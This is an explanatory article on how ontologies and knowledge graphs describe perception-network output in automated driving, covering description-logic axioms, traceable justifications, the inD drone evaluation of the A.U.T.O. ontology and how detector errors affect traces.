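# Ontologies and knowledge graphs for interpreting neural perception in safety-critical systems

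## What does it mean to describe a perception network's output with an ontology?

A perception network is a neural network that takes in sensor data, such as images from a car's camera, and outputs the class and position of each object it detects, with a confidence score. An ontology is a formal, shared description of the concepts in a domain, such as road traffic, and the relations between them. A knowledge graph stores facts about individual things as nodes joined by labelled links. Since the 2000s, researchers in automated driving have connected the three. One program translates the network's output into the ontology's vocabulary, and a second program, called a reasoner, derives what follows from the translated output.

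Describing a perception network's output with an ontology is attractive for safety-critical systems because every conclusion comes with the statements and rules behind it, in terms that a traffic engineer already uses, but it does not make the network itself any less opaque.

### One street scene in two forms

In a made-up scene, a car approaches a junction. Ahead of it a woman rides a bicycle, and further on a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. An object detector processes the camera image. Such detectors learn to predict class probabilities and the coordinates of a box around each object (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022, *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*). The left column below shows what a detector might return. The right column restates the scene as assertions, each a single statement about a particular thing. Most of the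 names come from the traffic ontology A.U.T.O., which Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) published with *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*.

| Detector output (class, score, box in pixels) | Assertions |
|---|---|
| person, 0.94, (412, 180, 470, 330) | Human(o1) |
| bicycle, 0.91, (400, 250, 492, 372) | Bicycle(o2) |
| person, 0.58, (803, 214, 829, 262) | Pedestrian(o3) |
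| van, 0.97, (690, 170, 812, 330) | Vehicle(o4) |
| no entry | rides(o1, o2) |
| no entry | Is_Occlusion(k1), is_occluded(k1, o3) |

Human(o1) means that the thing named o1 belongs to the concept Human, and rides(o1, o2) means that o1 rides o2. The occlusion has its own name, k1, because it involves three objects (the pedestrian, the van and the car whose view the van blocks) and a relation in this kind of logic joins only two.

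The last two rows have no counterpart in the detector's list. They come from the mapping step, where code or a model turns perception output into assertions. This step might infer riding from how two boxes overlap. Such code can be crude. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) builds on a scene-graph tool that runs an off-the-shelf detector and then applies hand-written heuristics for the relations. The heuristics for spatial relations treat everything in the scene as facing the same way.

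The right-hand column also leaves out the detector's confidence. The pedestrian scored 0.58 and the van 0.97, yet the column presents both as equally certain. Hummel (2009), in the doctoral thesis *Description Logic for Scene Understanding at the Example of Urban Road Intersections*, identifies weak treatment of uncertainty as a limitation of all logic-based formalisms. *KLDrive* (2026), a system that builds knowledge graphs from driving sensors, avoids relying on a single detector's hard decisions because a graph built that way is fragile.

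In return, the assertions support general operations. An engineer can ask for every vulnerable road user near a drivable lane without knowing which classes the detector has. A reasoner can infer facts that nobody wrote down, such as that o1 is a bicyclist. It can also compare a scene with stored knowledge. Westhofen and colleagues designed their ontology around several questions, including whether a perceived pedestrian moving at 40 km/h is consistent with that knowledge.

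A programmer could do all this for one scene without an ontology, using a few if-then statements over the detector's list. Hummel anticipates this objection and concedes that no single example can answer it. The claim is that the number of special-purpose rules grows rapidly as scenes vary, while one set of general axioms can serve all of them. That has to be tested empirically, and Hummel's own test was small, as the history below shows.

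### Axioms, rules and reasoners

The general part of such a system is the T-Box (terminological box), a set of axioms about concepts and relations. The statements about individuals, like those in the table, form the A-Box (assertional box). Three T-Box axioms from Westhofen and colleagues, with the labels spelled out, bear on the street scene:

- Bicyclist ≡ Human ⊓ ∃rides.Bicycle
- Occluded_Pedestrian ≡ Is_Occlusion ⊓ ∃is_occluded.Pedestrian
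- VRU_with_Road_Access ⊑ Vulnerable_Road_User ⊓ ∃is_near.Driveable_Lane

Concepts stand for sets. The sign ⊓ denotes the intersection of two sets, and ∃rides.Bicycle denotes the set of everything that rides at least one bicycle. The first axiom therefore equates bicyclists with humans who ride a bicycle. Given Human(o1), rides(o1, o2) and Bicycle(o2), a reasoner derives Bicyclist(o1). By the second axiom, k1 is a member of Occluded_Pedestrian. Here k1 is the occlusion, and the person is its subject.

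The third axiom uses ⊑ (inclusion) instead of ≡ (equivalence), so every vulnerable road user with road access must be near a drivable lane, but being near a lane does not by itself establish access. Westhofen and colleagues settled for this weaker form because "road access" is too vague to define exactly.

A chain of definitions also has to end in terms that the ontology does not formally define. "Rides" is defined in terms of "mounted", which has only a natural-language gloss (something physically and stably touches another object), so instances of mounting have to come from the data. Everything the logic derives about bicyclists therefore depends on how well the mapping step recognises mounting.

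These axioms are written in a description logic. Description logics are fragments of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Their designers limit what they can express so that reasoning is decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always halts with the correct answer. No such procedure exists for full first-order logic. The Web Ontology Language (OWL) is the web standard built on description logic. In *On the Potential of Logic and Reasoning in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Herron, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2024) divide the work of OWL reasoners into inferring new facts and checking for contradictions.

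An interpretation assigns a set of things to every concept and a set of pairs of things to every relation. It is a model of the T-Box and A-Box if it makes all their axioms and assertions true. A statement α follows from the T-Box and A-Box, written O ⊨ α, if it is true in every such model.

Some knowledge is hard to express in axioms of this form, so engineers add rules, which state that if all of certain conditions hold of some individuals, a conclusion also holds of them. In a simple example from Hummel, if a lane is part of a road and has a neighbouring lane, the neighbour is part of the same road. Relating three individuals in this way in the axioms would have made reasoning undecidable, and unrestricted rules can do the same. Hummel's rules also support fewer inferences than axioms do. From the axiom OneWayRoad ⊑ Road, a reasoner can conclude that anything that is not a road is not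 a one-way road, but the corresponding rule only lets it conclude that individuals known to be one-way roads are roads.

### Ontology or knowledge graph?

One convenient division is to put general axioms in the ontology and facts about individuals in the knowledge graph. *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026), written for biodiversity data, defines the ontology as the T-Box (the axioms) and says that a knowledge graph also contains an A-Box (the facts). Each relation in the table then becomes a triple, such as (o1, rides, o2), and the ontology specifies what "rides" may connect and what can be inferred from it. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph-based Methods for Automated Driving* (Luettin, Monka and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes a knowledge graph as a schema, the ontology, plus data that follow it.

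The literature uses "ontology" and "knowledge graph" more loosely. Westhofen and colleagues define an ontology as the T-Box and A-Box together. According to *Knowledge Engineering for Wind Energy* (2023), people often call an ontology filled with instances a knowledge graph or a knowledge base. Ehrlinger and Wöß, whose definition Hogan and colleagues discuss in *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), require a knowledge graph to apply a reasoner. By contrast, *OntoURL* (2025) describes knowledge graphs as usually lacking formal semantics, and *Ontology Interoperability* (2025) notes that some don't use an ontology.

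The confusion matters in practice because a reasoner cannot use a graph with no axioms to derive that o1 is a bicyclist, or to detect that two facts contradict each other, even though the graph can still be queried for what o1 rides. A paper with "knowledge graph" in its title may therefore describe a system that cannot give logical reasons for any of its outputs.

### What happens to things the network did not report

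In an example from Westhofen and colleagues, a street is empty except for one person in a carnival costume, and the detector misses the person's unusual outline. The A-Box therefore contains no traffic participant when someone asks the system whether there is one in the scene.

A conventional database answers no because it works under the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the stored facts do not establish as false. Hummel writes this as if KB ⊭ α then KB ⊨ ¬α, where KB is the knowledge base (T-Box and A-Box) and α is the statement in question. Description logic works under the open-world assumption, which treats a statement as unknown when the knowledge base establishes neither it nor its negation. Some models of the A-Box contain a traffic participant and others contain none, so it does not follow that one is present or that none is.

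Hummel considers the open-world assumption right for cameras, since a camera sees only part of a scene and a closed-world system cannot distinguish "false" from "unknown". The person in costume goes undetected under either assumption. An open-world reasoner does not conclude from the missing detection that the street is empty, but the vehicle still has to select an action.

A description logic reasoner does not assume that its data are complete, which is a drawback when they are. Hummel describes a junction for which a digital map lists all three roads. A reasoner will not classify it as a three-road junction, because the axioms don't rule out a fourth road. Someone has to state explicitly that the list is complete. Hummel, Thiemann and Lulcheva (2008), in *Scene Understanding of Urban Road Intersections with Description Logic*, did so by asserting that a road network contains at most as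 many roads, lanes and dividers as the map lists. They did not assume that the camera's detections were complete.

The mapping step can also introduce a closed-world assumption earlier. In the street scene, the detector reported "person" twice, and the A-Box has one Human and one Pedestrian. If the code wrote Pedestrian(o3) because it found no bicycle under that box, it treated an unreported bicycle as absent, and no downstream reasoner can detect this. Hummel and colleagues advise keeping such inferences out of the detection software. In their example, a programmer might hastily conclude "motorway" from a guard rail, although guard rails also occur on ordinary roads. The software should assert the guard rail and leave any inference about the road type to the knowledge base.

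### Describing the output and describing the inside

Concepts can be attached to a network's activations, the numbers its inner layers compute, as well as to its output. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) reviews examples of both. In one approach, people map the labels of the training data to concepts in an ontology, then use the ontology to justify the network's classifications. In another, researchers train a separate small network for each concept, which takes a layer's activations as input and returns the probability that the concept is relevant to the current input of the main network. Confalonieri and Guizzardi point out that this second approach can be inefficient, because layers have very many activations and not every concept can be recovered from every layer.

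Mapping the output and mapping the activations help answer different questions. Suppose that o3, the supposed pedestrian, is really a litter bin. A mapping of the output can explain why the system concluded that a van was hiding a pedestrian, because it lists the assertions and the axiom, and every step is logically valid. It can't explain why the network took a bin for a person. A mapping of the activations at least concerns the computation that produced this error, and could be used to test, for instance, whether a layer carries information about legs or a head when it processes that part of the image. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, for such tests, but finding the information in a layer doesn't show that the network used it.

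The word "explanation" can refer to explaining a conclusion about the street or explaining the network, and much of the overclaiming in this field comes from confusing the two. A chain of axioms can completely explain a conclusion about the street without containing any information about the network.

### From AnnieWAY to explainable AI

Westhofen and colleagues trace the use of ontologies in automated driving to RONNY, Hummel's road network ontology, and to AnnieWAY, the Karlsruhe team's car in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, an American race for driverless vehicles through a mock town. Kammel, Ziegler and colleagues report in *Team AnnieWAY's Autonomous System for the DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* that a hierarchical state machine, a program that switches between predefined driving behaviours, planned the car's manoeuvres in the race, so an ontology did not plan them.

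RONNY's documented test, in Hummel's thesis, covered 23 German intersections. The inputs came from a commercial map, satellite positioning and a stereo camera, except that Hummel entered the number of lanes by hand and simulated the camera's classification of lane dividers because that classifier was unfinished. At first the reasoner completed only 4 intersections within acceptable time and memory. After Hummel reformulated the assertions about the vehicle's position, it completed 10. It misclassified no lane at those 10, but it left many questions open, including whether bicycles were allowed in 33 of 42 lanes. These results are typical of deduction from correct inputs, and they reveal little about how the method handles a real detector's mistakes.

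Other groups then built ontologies for right of way at intersections, speed adaptation and turning assistance, and Luettin and colleagues list others for vehicles, drivers, routes and traffic scenes. Recent systems keep the same architecture. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (2026) converts structured perception results into scene facts under an OWL ontology and applies rules to derive risks between road users. *A Semantic Knowledge Graph Construction Pipeline for Vehicle Intention Prediction in nuScenes* (2026) creates one individual for each participant in each scene of nuScenes, a public driving dataset. It sorts these individuals into four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, movable object and infrastructure), which alone could not support the bicyclist axiom above.

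Meanwhile researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine learning understandable to people, took up ontologies for reasons of their own. Confalonieri and Guizzardi distinguish three roles:

- **Reference modelling.** The ontology is an agreed model of a domain or a system, which designers share when they specify what the system does and what counts as an explanation of it.
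- **Common-sense reasoning.** The ontology supplies background knowledge that a purely statistical explanation lacks. One method they describe approximates an opaque classifier with a decision tree and uses an ontology to favour more general concepts at the tree's branches, which made the trees easier for people to understand.
- **Knowledge refinement and complexity management.** The ontology lets an explanation move between levels of detail. A doctor reads that a patient has asymptomatic chest pain, an upsloping peak segment and an 89% risk of a heart attack; the patient reads "high blood pressure" and "high risk".

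Descriptions of perception output draw mostly on the first two. In all three, users may need the ontology itself explained, as Confalonieri and Guizzardi warn. Reasoning is also uncommon in published work. Herron and colleagues cite a survey of 476 papers that combine semantic web technology with machine learning, of which 20 mention using reasoning to infer knowledge. They tracked down 17 of those and found OWL reasoning in five.

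According to Luettin and colleagues, ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires a full specification of each component's behaviour and a way to verify every refinement against its specification. Training a network to recognise pedestrians from labelled images does not produce such a specification. Wörmann and colleagues write that developers also want to understand how a model processes its input so that they can find and remove its weaknesses. With written assertions and axioms, an engineer can check intermediate results one at a time. Westhofen and colleagues suggest that, after an incident, an investigator could use the reasoner to trace the inference that a pedestrian was occluded, then compare each assertion behind it with the recording.

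They also see a use for the ontology before any car is on the road. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, may cite the rate at which a detector misses pedestrians. That rate depends on whom the labellers of the test images counted as pedestrians. Another part of the argument may rely on statistics about how pedestrians behave on pavements. If those statistics include people on scooters but the labels don't, the two figures describe different populations.

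## How does a detection become a conclusion that can be traced?

Westhofen and colleagues built A.U.T.O. to find criticality phenomena in traffic scenes, ideally before anyone has to brake. A criticality phenomenon is a factor or combination of factors associated with an increased risk of an accident, such as heavy rain or an occluded pedestrian. To find these phenomena in recorded traffic, the researchers define each one in the T-Box, convert the recording into an A-Box, compute geometric relations in ordinary program code and run a reasoner over the result.

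### Defining a phenomenon

The researchers started from a catalogue of roughly 300 phenomena described in natural language. Formalising a phenomenon begins with the laws, standards and expert knowledge that give its terms their meaning. For "bicyclist illegitimately riding over pedestrian crossing", they used the German traffic regulations, under which cyclists cannot claim the right of way at such a crossing unless they dismount. They then broke the phrase into concepts and added those that the T-Box lacked. They defined each added concept using simpler ones, until they reached basic concepts such as "mounted", which have to come from the data.

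They organised the vocabulary with a six-layer model of the traffic environment:

1. the road network and traffic guidance objects, such as signs
2. roadside structures
3. temporary changes to either of these
4. dynamic objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians
5. environmental conditions, such as rain
6. digital information

Each layer has a core and exchangeable modules. The core of the road network layer contains "lane", while separate modules cover German and Dutch cycle lanes, so the general axioms about lanes stay the same across countries. Time, geometry, physics and perception span more than one layer and have separate ontologies. By 2024, A.U.T.O. contained 1,449 axioms over 676 concepts and 213 relations (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2024, *Answering Temporal Conjunctive Queries over Description Logic Ontologies for Situation Recognition*).

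Many phenomena are too vague or too broad to define exactly, so the method also allows definitions that give only a sufficient or only a necessary condition. The type of definition limits what a reasoner can conclude.

| Form of definition | Example | What it lets a reasoner establish |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (≡) | Occluded pedestrian: an occlusion whose hidden object is a pedestrian | Presence or absence |
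| Sufficient (⊒) | Misconduct: includes driving at night without lights | Presence only |
| Necessary (⊑) | Vulnerable road user with road access: must be near a drivable lane | Absence only |

A reasoner given only the necessary condition could never identify a vulnerable road user with road access, yet the evaluation counts such people. The appendix to the 2022 paper instead defines the phenomenon exactly, as a pedestrian or bicyclist less than 4 metres from a drivable lane. The inference works only because the researchers replaced a vague idea with a distance they chose.

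### From recorded objects to assertions

The recordings come in a format called OMEGA, which lists the objects in a scene along with map and weather data. A script converts each object into assertions, which is straightforward because the researchers developed the format and the ontology together. OMEGA uses the closed-world assumption, so it needs an explicit "unknown" value for properties such as the colour of a lane marking. The script can leave out an unknown colour, since a reasoner treats a missing statement as unknown.

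A description logic cannot do the trigonometry needed to tell from coordinates whether a van blocks someone's view, so Westhofen and colleagues attach Python functions to concepts and relations. The function for "near" compares a distance with a 4-metre threshold. The function for intersecting paths extends each road user's heading as a straight line. It then checks whether the lines cross and whether the two travel times to the crossing point add up to less than 8 seconds and differ by less than 3 seconds.

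For occlusion, the code picks a viewpoint inside the observer's outline and assumes an all-round view up to a fixed range. It finds the leftmost and rightmost points of every object that has any height and marks the area behind the object as hidden. It then calculates what share of the target's area is hidden. If the share d is above zero, the code creates a new individual and writes a set of assertions about it. In the street scene from the previous section, with the observing car named e0, these would be:

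- Is_Occlusion(k1)
- is_occluded(k1, o3), where o3 is the pedestrian
- is_occluded_by(k1, o4), where o4 is the van
- is_occluded_for(k1, e0)
- has_occlusion_rate(k1, d)

The calculation is two-dimensional, so a knee-high wall hides a pedestrian as completely as a van does. Any overlap counts, however small.

The code and the reasoner then alternate. The code adds every relation it can compute, and the reasoner applies the axioms and rules to the enlarged A-Box. For example, if the code finds that a stationary car overlaps a parking lane, the reasoner infers that the car is a parked vehicle. New conclusions can make further functions applicable, so the cycle repeats until the code has nothing to add. In *Beyond Retrieval Relevance*, a reasoner also applies its 177 rules repeatedly until no new assertion follows.

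### What a justification contains

Let O be the set of all axioms, rules and assertions, and let α be a statement that follows from it. A subset J of O is a justification for α if

- J ⊨ α, and
- J′ ⊭ α for every proper subset J′ of J.

The first condition requires J to be enough for the conclusion, and the second requires every member of J to be necessary within it.

Suppose the pedestrian o3 stands 2.5 metres from a drivable lane, l1. The statement to justify is that k1 is an occlusion hiding a pedestrian who has road access:

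α = (Occluded_Pedestrian ⊓ ∃is_occluded.VRU_with_Road_Access)(k1)

Three axioms from the appendix are relevant, with the labels spelled out:

- T1: Occluded_Pedestrian ≡ Is_Occlusion ⊓ ∃is_occluded.Pedestrian
- T2: Vulnerable_Road_User ≡ Bicyclist ⊔ Pedestrian
- T3: VRU_with_Road_Access ≡ Vulnerable_Road_User ⊓ ∃is_near.Driveable_Lane

The sign ⊔ denotes union, so T2 defines a vulnerable road user as a bicyclist or a pedestrian. The A-Box supplies five assertions: Pedestrian(o3), Is_Occlusion(k1), is_occluded(k1, o3), is_near(o3, l1) and Driveable_Lane(l1).

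The reasoner derives from Pedestrian(o3) and T2 that o3 is a vulnerable road user. Adding the two lane assertions and T3, it derives VRU_with_Road_Access(o3). It derives Occluded_Pedestrian(k1) from the two occlusion assertions, Pedestrian(o3) and T1. Since k1 hides o3, α follows. Removing any of the eight statements breaks the derivation, so together they form a justification.

The mapping step has to assert Pedestrian(o3) directly. A.U.T.O. defines a pedestrian as a human who drives no vehicle, and under the open-world assumption a reasoner cannot conclude that o3 drives no vehicle from the absence of a "drives" statement.

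The trace extends further back than the justification, to the perception output and the code. An auditor could check each of the following:

| Item | Source | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "person, 0.58" and its box | Detector | Whether the image shows a person there |
| Position of o3 in metres | Conversion from image to road coordinates | Camera calibration, or a second sensor |
| Pedestrian(o3) | Mapping step | Whether the person is on foot |
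| Driveable_Lane(l1) | Map | Whether the map is current and the lane is open to vehicles |
| is_near(o3, l1) | Distance code | The distance, the points it runs between and the 4-metre limit |
| Is_Occlusion(k1), is_occluded(k1, o3) | Occlusion code | The outlines, the viewpoint and the visibility range |
| T1 | T-Box | Whether a barely covered pedestrian should count as occluded |
| T2 | T-Box | Whether the definition leaves anyone out, such as motorcyclists |
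| T3 | T-Box | Whether being near a lane amounts to having access to it |
| The derivation of α | Reasoner | Whether a second reasoner reaches the same result |

The van does not appear in the justification. T1 requires only that something hides the pedestrian, so minimality removes is_occluded_by(k1, o4). It also removes the observer, so α would hold just as well if the pedestrian were hidden only from a parked car across the street. If the question is about the view from a particular vehicle, α has to include that vehicle.

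A conclusion can also have several justifications. If a second drivable lane lies within 4 metres of the pedestrian, replacing l1 with that lane gives another justification. If an auditor then finds that l1 is closed to traffic, the first justification fails, but the conclusion still follows from the other. The conclusion is unsupported only if every justification loses at least one member.

Realistic justifications can be much longer than this one. The 39 rules for inferring a risk in *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* have ten conditions on average and up to 20. Other rules must first derive some of those conditions.

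The evaluation by Westhofen and colleagues covers the phenomena that the system inferred and does not test explanations of this kind.

### What the drone recordings showed

The evaluation used inD, a dataset of drone recordings from four junctions in Aachen, Germany. The researchers chose four scenarios at each junction, for a total of 16 scenarios and about three minutes of recording. Sampling these once a second gave 183 scenes with 361 road users. The system inferred 114,922 phenomena, an average of 628 per scene.

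Most of these phenomena have little to do with danger. Occluded road infrastructure, such as a lane marking behind a car, makes up about 76% to 95% of them, depending on the junction. The researchers concede that such occlusions play at best a minor role in criticality and that the definition needs narrowing. They also report an average of 1.74 phenomena per scene and road user, which is misleadingly low because it divides the 628 phenomena by all 361 road users, although any one scene contains only a fraction of them. When each junction is counted separately, occluded infrastructure alone accounts for between 13 and 48 phenomena per road user in each scene.

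At one junction the system also found 1.3 occluded pedestrians per road user in each scene. This is possible because the system counts each pair of observer and pedestrian separately, including pairs in which the view is only slightly blocked.

A separate, hand-picked example shows the method at its most useful. In a conflict lasting 6.6 seconds, a car approached a junction while a pedestrian stood behind parked vehicles. The system inferred that the car and pedestrian were hidden from each other, that their relative speed was high, that the driver was passing parked vehicles and that the pedestrian had access to the road. The two then came close to each other, and the driver braked hard and stopped just before the junction.

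The system did not report a strong braking manoeuvre because the car's deceleration was just below the 4.61 m/s² threshold for motor vehicles. Westhofen and colleagues present this as a limitation of yes-or-no definitions and suggest thresholds that depend on the situation. Traces are also limited here, because a justification exists only for a statement that follows from the knowledge base. An auditor who reviews the system's conclusions one by one will find nothing about braking. Someone has to suspect the omission and ask about it before a reasoner can supply a counterexample, a possible state of affairs that fits everything in the knowledge base but contains no strong braking.

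In another selected scenario, two vehicles passed each other so closely that the time to collision fell to 0.6 seconds. An occlusion between them had ended about three seconds before the danger measures began to worsen. This order fits the idea that occlusions are early warning signs, but one selected case cannot establish it, and the data from all 16 scenarios add little support. Only eight car-pedestrian pairs had intersecting paths. Seven of these also had an occlusion, but so did 846 of the 1,378 pairs without intersecting paths. The correlation between occlusion and intersecting paths was 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

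None of this tests a neural detector. The researchers assumed that the A-Box represented the scene perfectly and left uncertain inputs to future work. The drone also makes the task easier by recording the pedestrian and the parked cars from above. A camera in the approaching car might not show the pedestrian, and then the A-Box would have no Pedestrian assertion from which to infer an occluded pedestrian.

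*Beyond Retrieval Relevance* describes a way around this for one case. The car's front camera shows another vehicle braking suddenly, but not the pedestrian who caused it. The rules classify the braking as unexpected because it has no visible cause, infer a hidden cause, and conclude that this hidden cause puts the car at risk. These rules contain only positive conditions, so the system has to assert "no visible cause" explicitly before they can use it. An auditor would want to know how the system established this, since a missed detection could produce the same assertion.

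### What the reasoning costs

The researchers formalised 16 of the roughly 300 phenomena. Formalising each one required agreeing on its meaning as well as writing the logic. Someone has to maintain these definitions as new kinds of vehicle and behaviour appear.

The reasoning also takes a lot of computation. An inD scene can contain about 280 individuals, so three scenes a second for 30 seconds give about 25,000 individuals and more than 600 million possible pairs. (The paper gives ten times as many individuals, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Westhofen and colleagues avoid most of these pairs by reasoning over one scene at a time, since the distance between a lane in one scene and a car in another is irrelevant. For phenomena that extend over time, they merge the scenes and keep only the individuals that matter to temporal definitions. Even so, they report that their reasoner,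 Pellet, used a great deal of time and memory, and they left temporal phenomena out of the 16-scenario test. They also found that many reasoners were either unmaintained or absorbed into proprietary products.

Conditions over time are hard to express as well as slow to compute. A driver passes a parked car if the car is ahead in one scene, behind in a later one, and neither in every scene between. The rules in A.U.T.O. cannot state a condition on every scene between two others, so the definition of passing is written in Python. The reasoner receives only the resulting assertion, so a justification will include "passing" but none of the steps used to derive it. Anyone who doubts the assertion has to read the code.

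The 2024 follow-up returns to a formal language for such conditions, combining database queries with operators such as "eventually" and "until". It tested four queries on synthetic 20-second traffic scenarios with ten time points a second. The fastest run took 25.54 seconds, others took hours, and a search for vehicles changing lanes without signalling exceeded the ten-hour limit on all but the smallest version of one junction. *Temporal Conjunctive Query Answering via Rewriting* (Westhofen, Jung and Neider, 2025) reports a new method that outperforms earlier ones, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

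Simpler questions over a graph take far less time. In *G-MARK* (2026), a system for cooperative driving, the reasoning step takes less than 1.4 milliseconds. With data loading and scene preparation, but not perception, the total is 10 to 14 milliseconds for tasks about the current moment and about 33 milliseconds for tasks about motion over time. *KLDrive*, which uses a language model to work through questions about a scene, takes 1.26 seconds per question on average and is intended for offline use. The tasks and hardware differ too much to rank the systems, but the range shows that knowing a system reasons over a knowledge graph is not enough to tell whether it is fast or slow.

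### Letting a language model write the steps

Much of this effort goes into writing the knowledge down in advance. *NeSy-CSA* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed knowledge base by having a language model construct the reasoning for each new task. The system explains why a simulated test scenario ended in a failure, such as a collision.

The language model first proposes factors that might matter and writes code to measure each one. A statistical filter keeps those that clearly differ between failed and successful runs, which reduces the average number of factors from 11.25 to 2.75. The model then plans a sequence of subtasks, each of which may use the results of earlier ones. It decides which subtasks can be expressed as a calculation or logical test with a checkable result, and for these it assembles a program from a library of basic functions. It answers the other subtasks itself.

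To evaluate the explanations, Chu and colleagues changed the scenario parameters that were given as causes in each one, within set limits, and reran the simulation. In urban driving, this turned 61% of the failures into successes, compared with 48% to 54% for three simpler ways of using a language model. The average across four environments, including urban driving and aircraft collision avoidance, was 79%. It fell to 65% when the language model handled every subtask without programs. They did not test random parameter changes as a baseline, so it is unclear how many failures any sizeable change would have fixed.

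Only some steps in the resulting trace can be checked by recalculation. In one example, three simulated agents each have to reach a landmark, and the run fails. A program finds that the second agent finished 0.22 units from its landmark, when the limit was 0.2. Anyone can repeat that calculation. The final explanation attributes the failure to the agent's "insufficient progress" under coordinated movement. This interpretation does not follow from the measurements in the way that α follows from J. An auditor can inspect the inputs and the answer for such a step, but no minimal set of premises guarantees the answer.

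The programs need scrutiny too, because the language model wrote them and no group of experts agreed on the definitions they contain. The system checks that the steps are in order and that their inputs and outputs fit together, but this does not establish that a step measures what its name suggests. However, the repeated simulations test whether a factor affected the outcome, while a justification can show that a pedestrian was occluded without showing that the occlusion affected the braking.

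Like the inD evaluation, this one bypasses perception. The system mostly reads states and trajectories directly from the simulator.

### A robot that starts from images

In *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action*, presented at a robotics workshop in December 2025, De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman use a segmentation network to find walls, people, robots and restricted zones in camera images. The network assigns a class to every pixel, and a mapping step turns the resulting regions into triples under an ontology of 31 classes. A validator then checks the triples against 14 constraints written in SHACL, a web standard for conditions that a graph must satisfy. For example, the validator reports a violation if the robot's region in the image overlaps a restricted zone by more than a set amount.

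For each violation, the system reports the constraint, the triples that broke it, and the smallest change that would fix it. In the paper's example, a robot entered a restricted zone at 1.28 m/s, and slowing to 0.5 m/s would have satisfied the constraint. But another of the paper's rules treats any presence in a restricted zone as a violation, whatever the speed, so the slower robot would still break that rule.

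Each validation query took 10 milliseconds or less. A route planner that used the results kept a minimum distance of 4.8 pixels from hazards instead of 4.2, but the violation rate stayed at 11.8%. De Gasperis and colleagues say they evaluated both planners on identical sets of trajectories, which is hard to reconcile with the difference in distance. The paper also names one segmentation network when describing the method and another when describing the experiments. It shows that a rule checker can process image regions quickly, but it is weak evidence that the robot becomes safer.

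### Where the trace starts

Even in the robot's case, the trace begins with the network's output and contains nothing about how the pixels led to the label. The same is true in the case of the litter bin that a detector mistook for a pedestrian.

The approach also assumes that the system produces an output from which a trace can start. Luettin and colleagues show the standard components of an automated driving system as a sequence from perception through scene understanding to motion planning. Engineers can read the list of objects as it passes between these components. An end-to-end model, trained to turn sensor data directly into a planned path, may have no such list. Engineers could run a separate detector beside it and build a trace from that detector's output, but the driving model might have represented the scene quite differently.

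A planner can also receive the list, and the conclusions drawn from it, without depending on them much. In *Beyond Retrieval Relevance*, the inferred risks go to a vision-language model, which processes images and text together and guides a second network that plans the car's path. Both also receive information from the cameras. Without the inferred risks, the system's overall planning score fell only from 64.18 to 61.55. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 90.29 to 86.22, so the risks do influence the driving on average. In a single scene, however, the car might have braked for a hidden pedestrian that the system inferred, or for something in the image that no rule covers. The justification for the risk is the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to run the scene again without the inferred risk and see whether the planned path changes.

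## What happens to the trace when perception is wrong or unsure?

In the inD evaluation, the researchers assumed that the initial A-Box was correct. A detector in a moving car makes mistakes, and the mapping step turns them into assertions that look like correct ones. A reasoner then draws valid conclusions from false premises. Some mistakes put a false statement in the trace that an auditor may be able to discover afterwards, but others leave nothing there to inspect.

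### Six kinds of error

| Error | Example | Can an auditor find it from the trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The detector does not report the pedestrian behind the van | No. There is no assertion, and usually no conclusion to examine |
| False object | The detector reports a pedestrian who is only a picture on a poster | Yes, if a conclusion depends on it, because the trace leads back to a box in the image |
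| Wrong class | A litter bin becomes a pedestrian, or a pedestrian becomes a post | The bin, yes, through the false warning. The pedestrian, no, because the warning is missing |
| Wrong attribute or position | A pedestrian appears 0.4 m closer to the lane than she is | Only with a second measurement, since the recorded distance looks normal |
| Broken identity over time | A pedestrian walks behind the van and comes out with a new name | Rarely. Each scene is correct by itself |
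| No suitable concept | A motorised tricycle meets an ontology of cars, bicycles and pedestrians | Sometimes, if the mapping step forced it into a class that the image contradicts |

Missed and false objects affect the trace differently because description logics are monotonic: if O ⊆ O′ and O ⊨ α, then O′ ⊨ α. Leaving out an assertion can therefore remove conclusions but never add them. If perception reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the system can produce a warning that someone can trace back to the image and dismiss. Missing a real pedestrian can only remove warnings, so an audit that works backwards from the system's conclusions will find false alarms but overlook misses, which are usually more dangerous.

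Identity errors matter for anything that extends over time. Westhofen and colleagues represent a road user as a separate individual in each scene and link these individuals with a relation called identical_to. In a car, a tracker (a program that matches detections from one frame to the next) would have to supply the links. If it loses a pedestrian halfway through a six-second wait at the kerb, the A-Box may contain two separate three-second waits, which do not satisfy a definition that requires five seconds of waiting. The reasoner will not conclude that there were two people either, because OWL allows two names to refer to the same thing unless someone states that they differ.

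The tricycle example comes from *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020), which notes that tricycles are common in Asian cities and very rare in western Europe. According to *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a perception module may misclassify an unknown object, treat it cautiously as an obstacle or miss it. An ontology with a general class such as Traffic_Participant can limit the error, because the mapping step can then make a less specific claim that is still true. But many detectors choose from a fixed list of specific classes and cannot report "some kind of traffic participant".

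### When the detector reports nobody

Suppose the detector misses pedestrian o3, and a planner checks whether a pedestrian is near lane l1. As with the person in the carnival costume, the answer is "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world assumption.

A rule such as "if no pedestrian is near the lane, keep the current speed" applies when the system concludes that no pedestrian is there, and the trace then contains a clear justification for not slowing down. The rule does not apply if the system records the presence of a pedestrian as "unknown".

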